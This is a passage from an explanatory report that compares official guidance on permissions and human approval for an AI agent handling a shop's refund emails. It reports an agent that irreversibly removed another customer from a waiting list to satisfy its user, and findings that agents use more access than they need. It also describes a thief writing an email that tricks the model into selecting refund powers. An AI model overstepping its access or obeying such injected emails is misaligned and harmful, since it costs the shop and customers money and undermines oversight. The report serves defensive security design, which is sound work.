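| David C | Yes, with its privileges reduced to the sender's | Only if the customer could get the refund without staff | What a sender is entitled to do |
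| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Only if the mailbox is not sensitive | Only if the task is low-risk, and probably with approval at first | What counts as low-risk |
| IMDA | Yes, after a risk assessment | With approval, or perhaps below a set amount | How much remaining risk is tolerable |
| OWASP | Yes, with a tool that does little else | Yes, if the payment system checks each request | How much agency is excessive |
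| AWS | Yes, as untrusted input | Yes, with narrow privileges, unless refunds are critical | Which actions are critical |

The six agencies' advice is the strictest if the shop takes it literally. Customers' emails contain names, addresses and sometimes details of an illness or a divorce. It is hard to call even an ordinary support mailbox non-sensitive, so the shop might have to limit the agent to questions about opening hours. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted and could not reverse the change.

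OWASP is more permissive about the task, but it recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check every request and decide whether to allow it. Checking every request is Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor. In the shop, the payment system would compare the refund with the order record, however convincing the model's explanation was.

### When a person has to approve

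All the documents that call for human approval leave the shop to decide where to require it. AWS reserves it for "critical actions". The six agencies want it where an error would be costly or difficult to reverse, and say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when it is necessary. A single £30 refund hardly qualifies, but a few hundred of them in one day might, so the shop also needs a cumulative limit.

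IMDA gives more examples, and they are harder to reconcile. It lists making payments and sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. On that reading, a person would approve both the refund and the email announcing it. Elsewhere, IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

Requiring approval for every reply, not just for refunds, adds a lot of work. To use invented figures, suppose the shop receives 400 emails a day, 60 of them lead to refunds, and each approval takes a minute. Approving only the refunds would take an hour a day. Approving every reply as well would take seven hours and forty minutes, so the shop would need an employee working almost full time to supervise the agent.

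To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, so the shop would learn more by occasionally inserting a fake bad refund and seeing whether the reviewer catches it, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment.

### The minimum for an open-ended job

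Every document except David C's post explicitly recommends least privilege or something close to it, but the principle is harder to apply when the task is loosely defined. An agent that reports delivery dates only needs to read one order at a time. An agent that "resolves complaints" might need to refund a kettle, send a replacement, correct an address or offer a discount, depending on the complaint.

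Let *N(e)* be the authority that the agent needs to deal with email *e*. If the shop fixes the agent's permissions in advance, they have to cover every email it might receive:

*G* = ∪ *N(e)*, over all emails *e* that the agent should handle

For a broad job, *G* may include almost everything the support department can do. The shop could instead grant only *N(e)* for each email, usually much less. But finding out what an email needs requires reading it, and if a model does the reading, a thief can write an email that seems to need a refund. The worst case is then the most powerful set of permissions the model can select. The same problem arises when Dayos's agent reads a request and decides how urgent and complex it is. The arrangement is safe only if a request that the agent misclassifies still cannot trigger an action from a higher tier.

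The most practical guidance is AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, which recommends starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. An AWS tool can then draft narrower policies from logs of what the agent has used. Separate limits cap the agent's permissions even if someone changes its policies, and credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes.

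The *FORTIS* study found that agents often use more access than they need. Logs record that use, so a policy drafted from them would preserve the excess. The logs could also omit permissions that the agent needs only rarely. If the shop has not recalled a product this year, the permission to refund a whole batch will look unnecessary until it does. AWS warns against the usual reaction to such gaps, which is to add permissions after every access error without checking whether the agent had a legitimate reason for the request.

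Short-lived credentials aren't enough to limit what an agent can do either. An agent that issues one refund every ten seconds can issue 90 with a fifteen-minute credential, and it may get another when that one expires. The time limit mainly helps against someone who steals the credential.

IMDA and the six agencies would make the agent's job less open-ended. IMDA recommends written procedures that constrain the agent's steps, and the agencies recommend explicit control flows and permissions that expire when each subtask ends. The shop might write one procedure for broken items and another for late deliveries, and send everything else to a person. This works insofar as customers' problems fit the procedures.

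David C's rule limits the agent's authority to the sender's rights, so builders don't have to define the minimum each task needs. The shop only has to decide what a customer may do without permission, instead of predicting every complaint. If resolving a complaint takes more authority than that, the agent that read the email cannot finish the job, and someone or something else has to.
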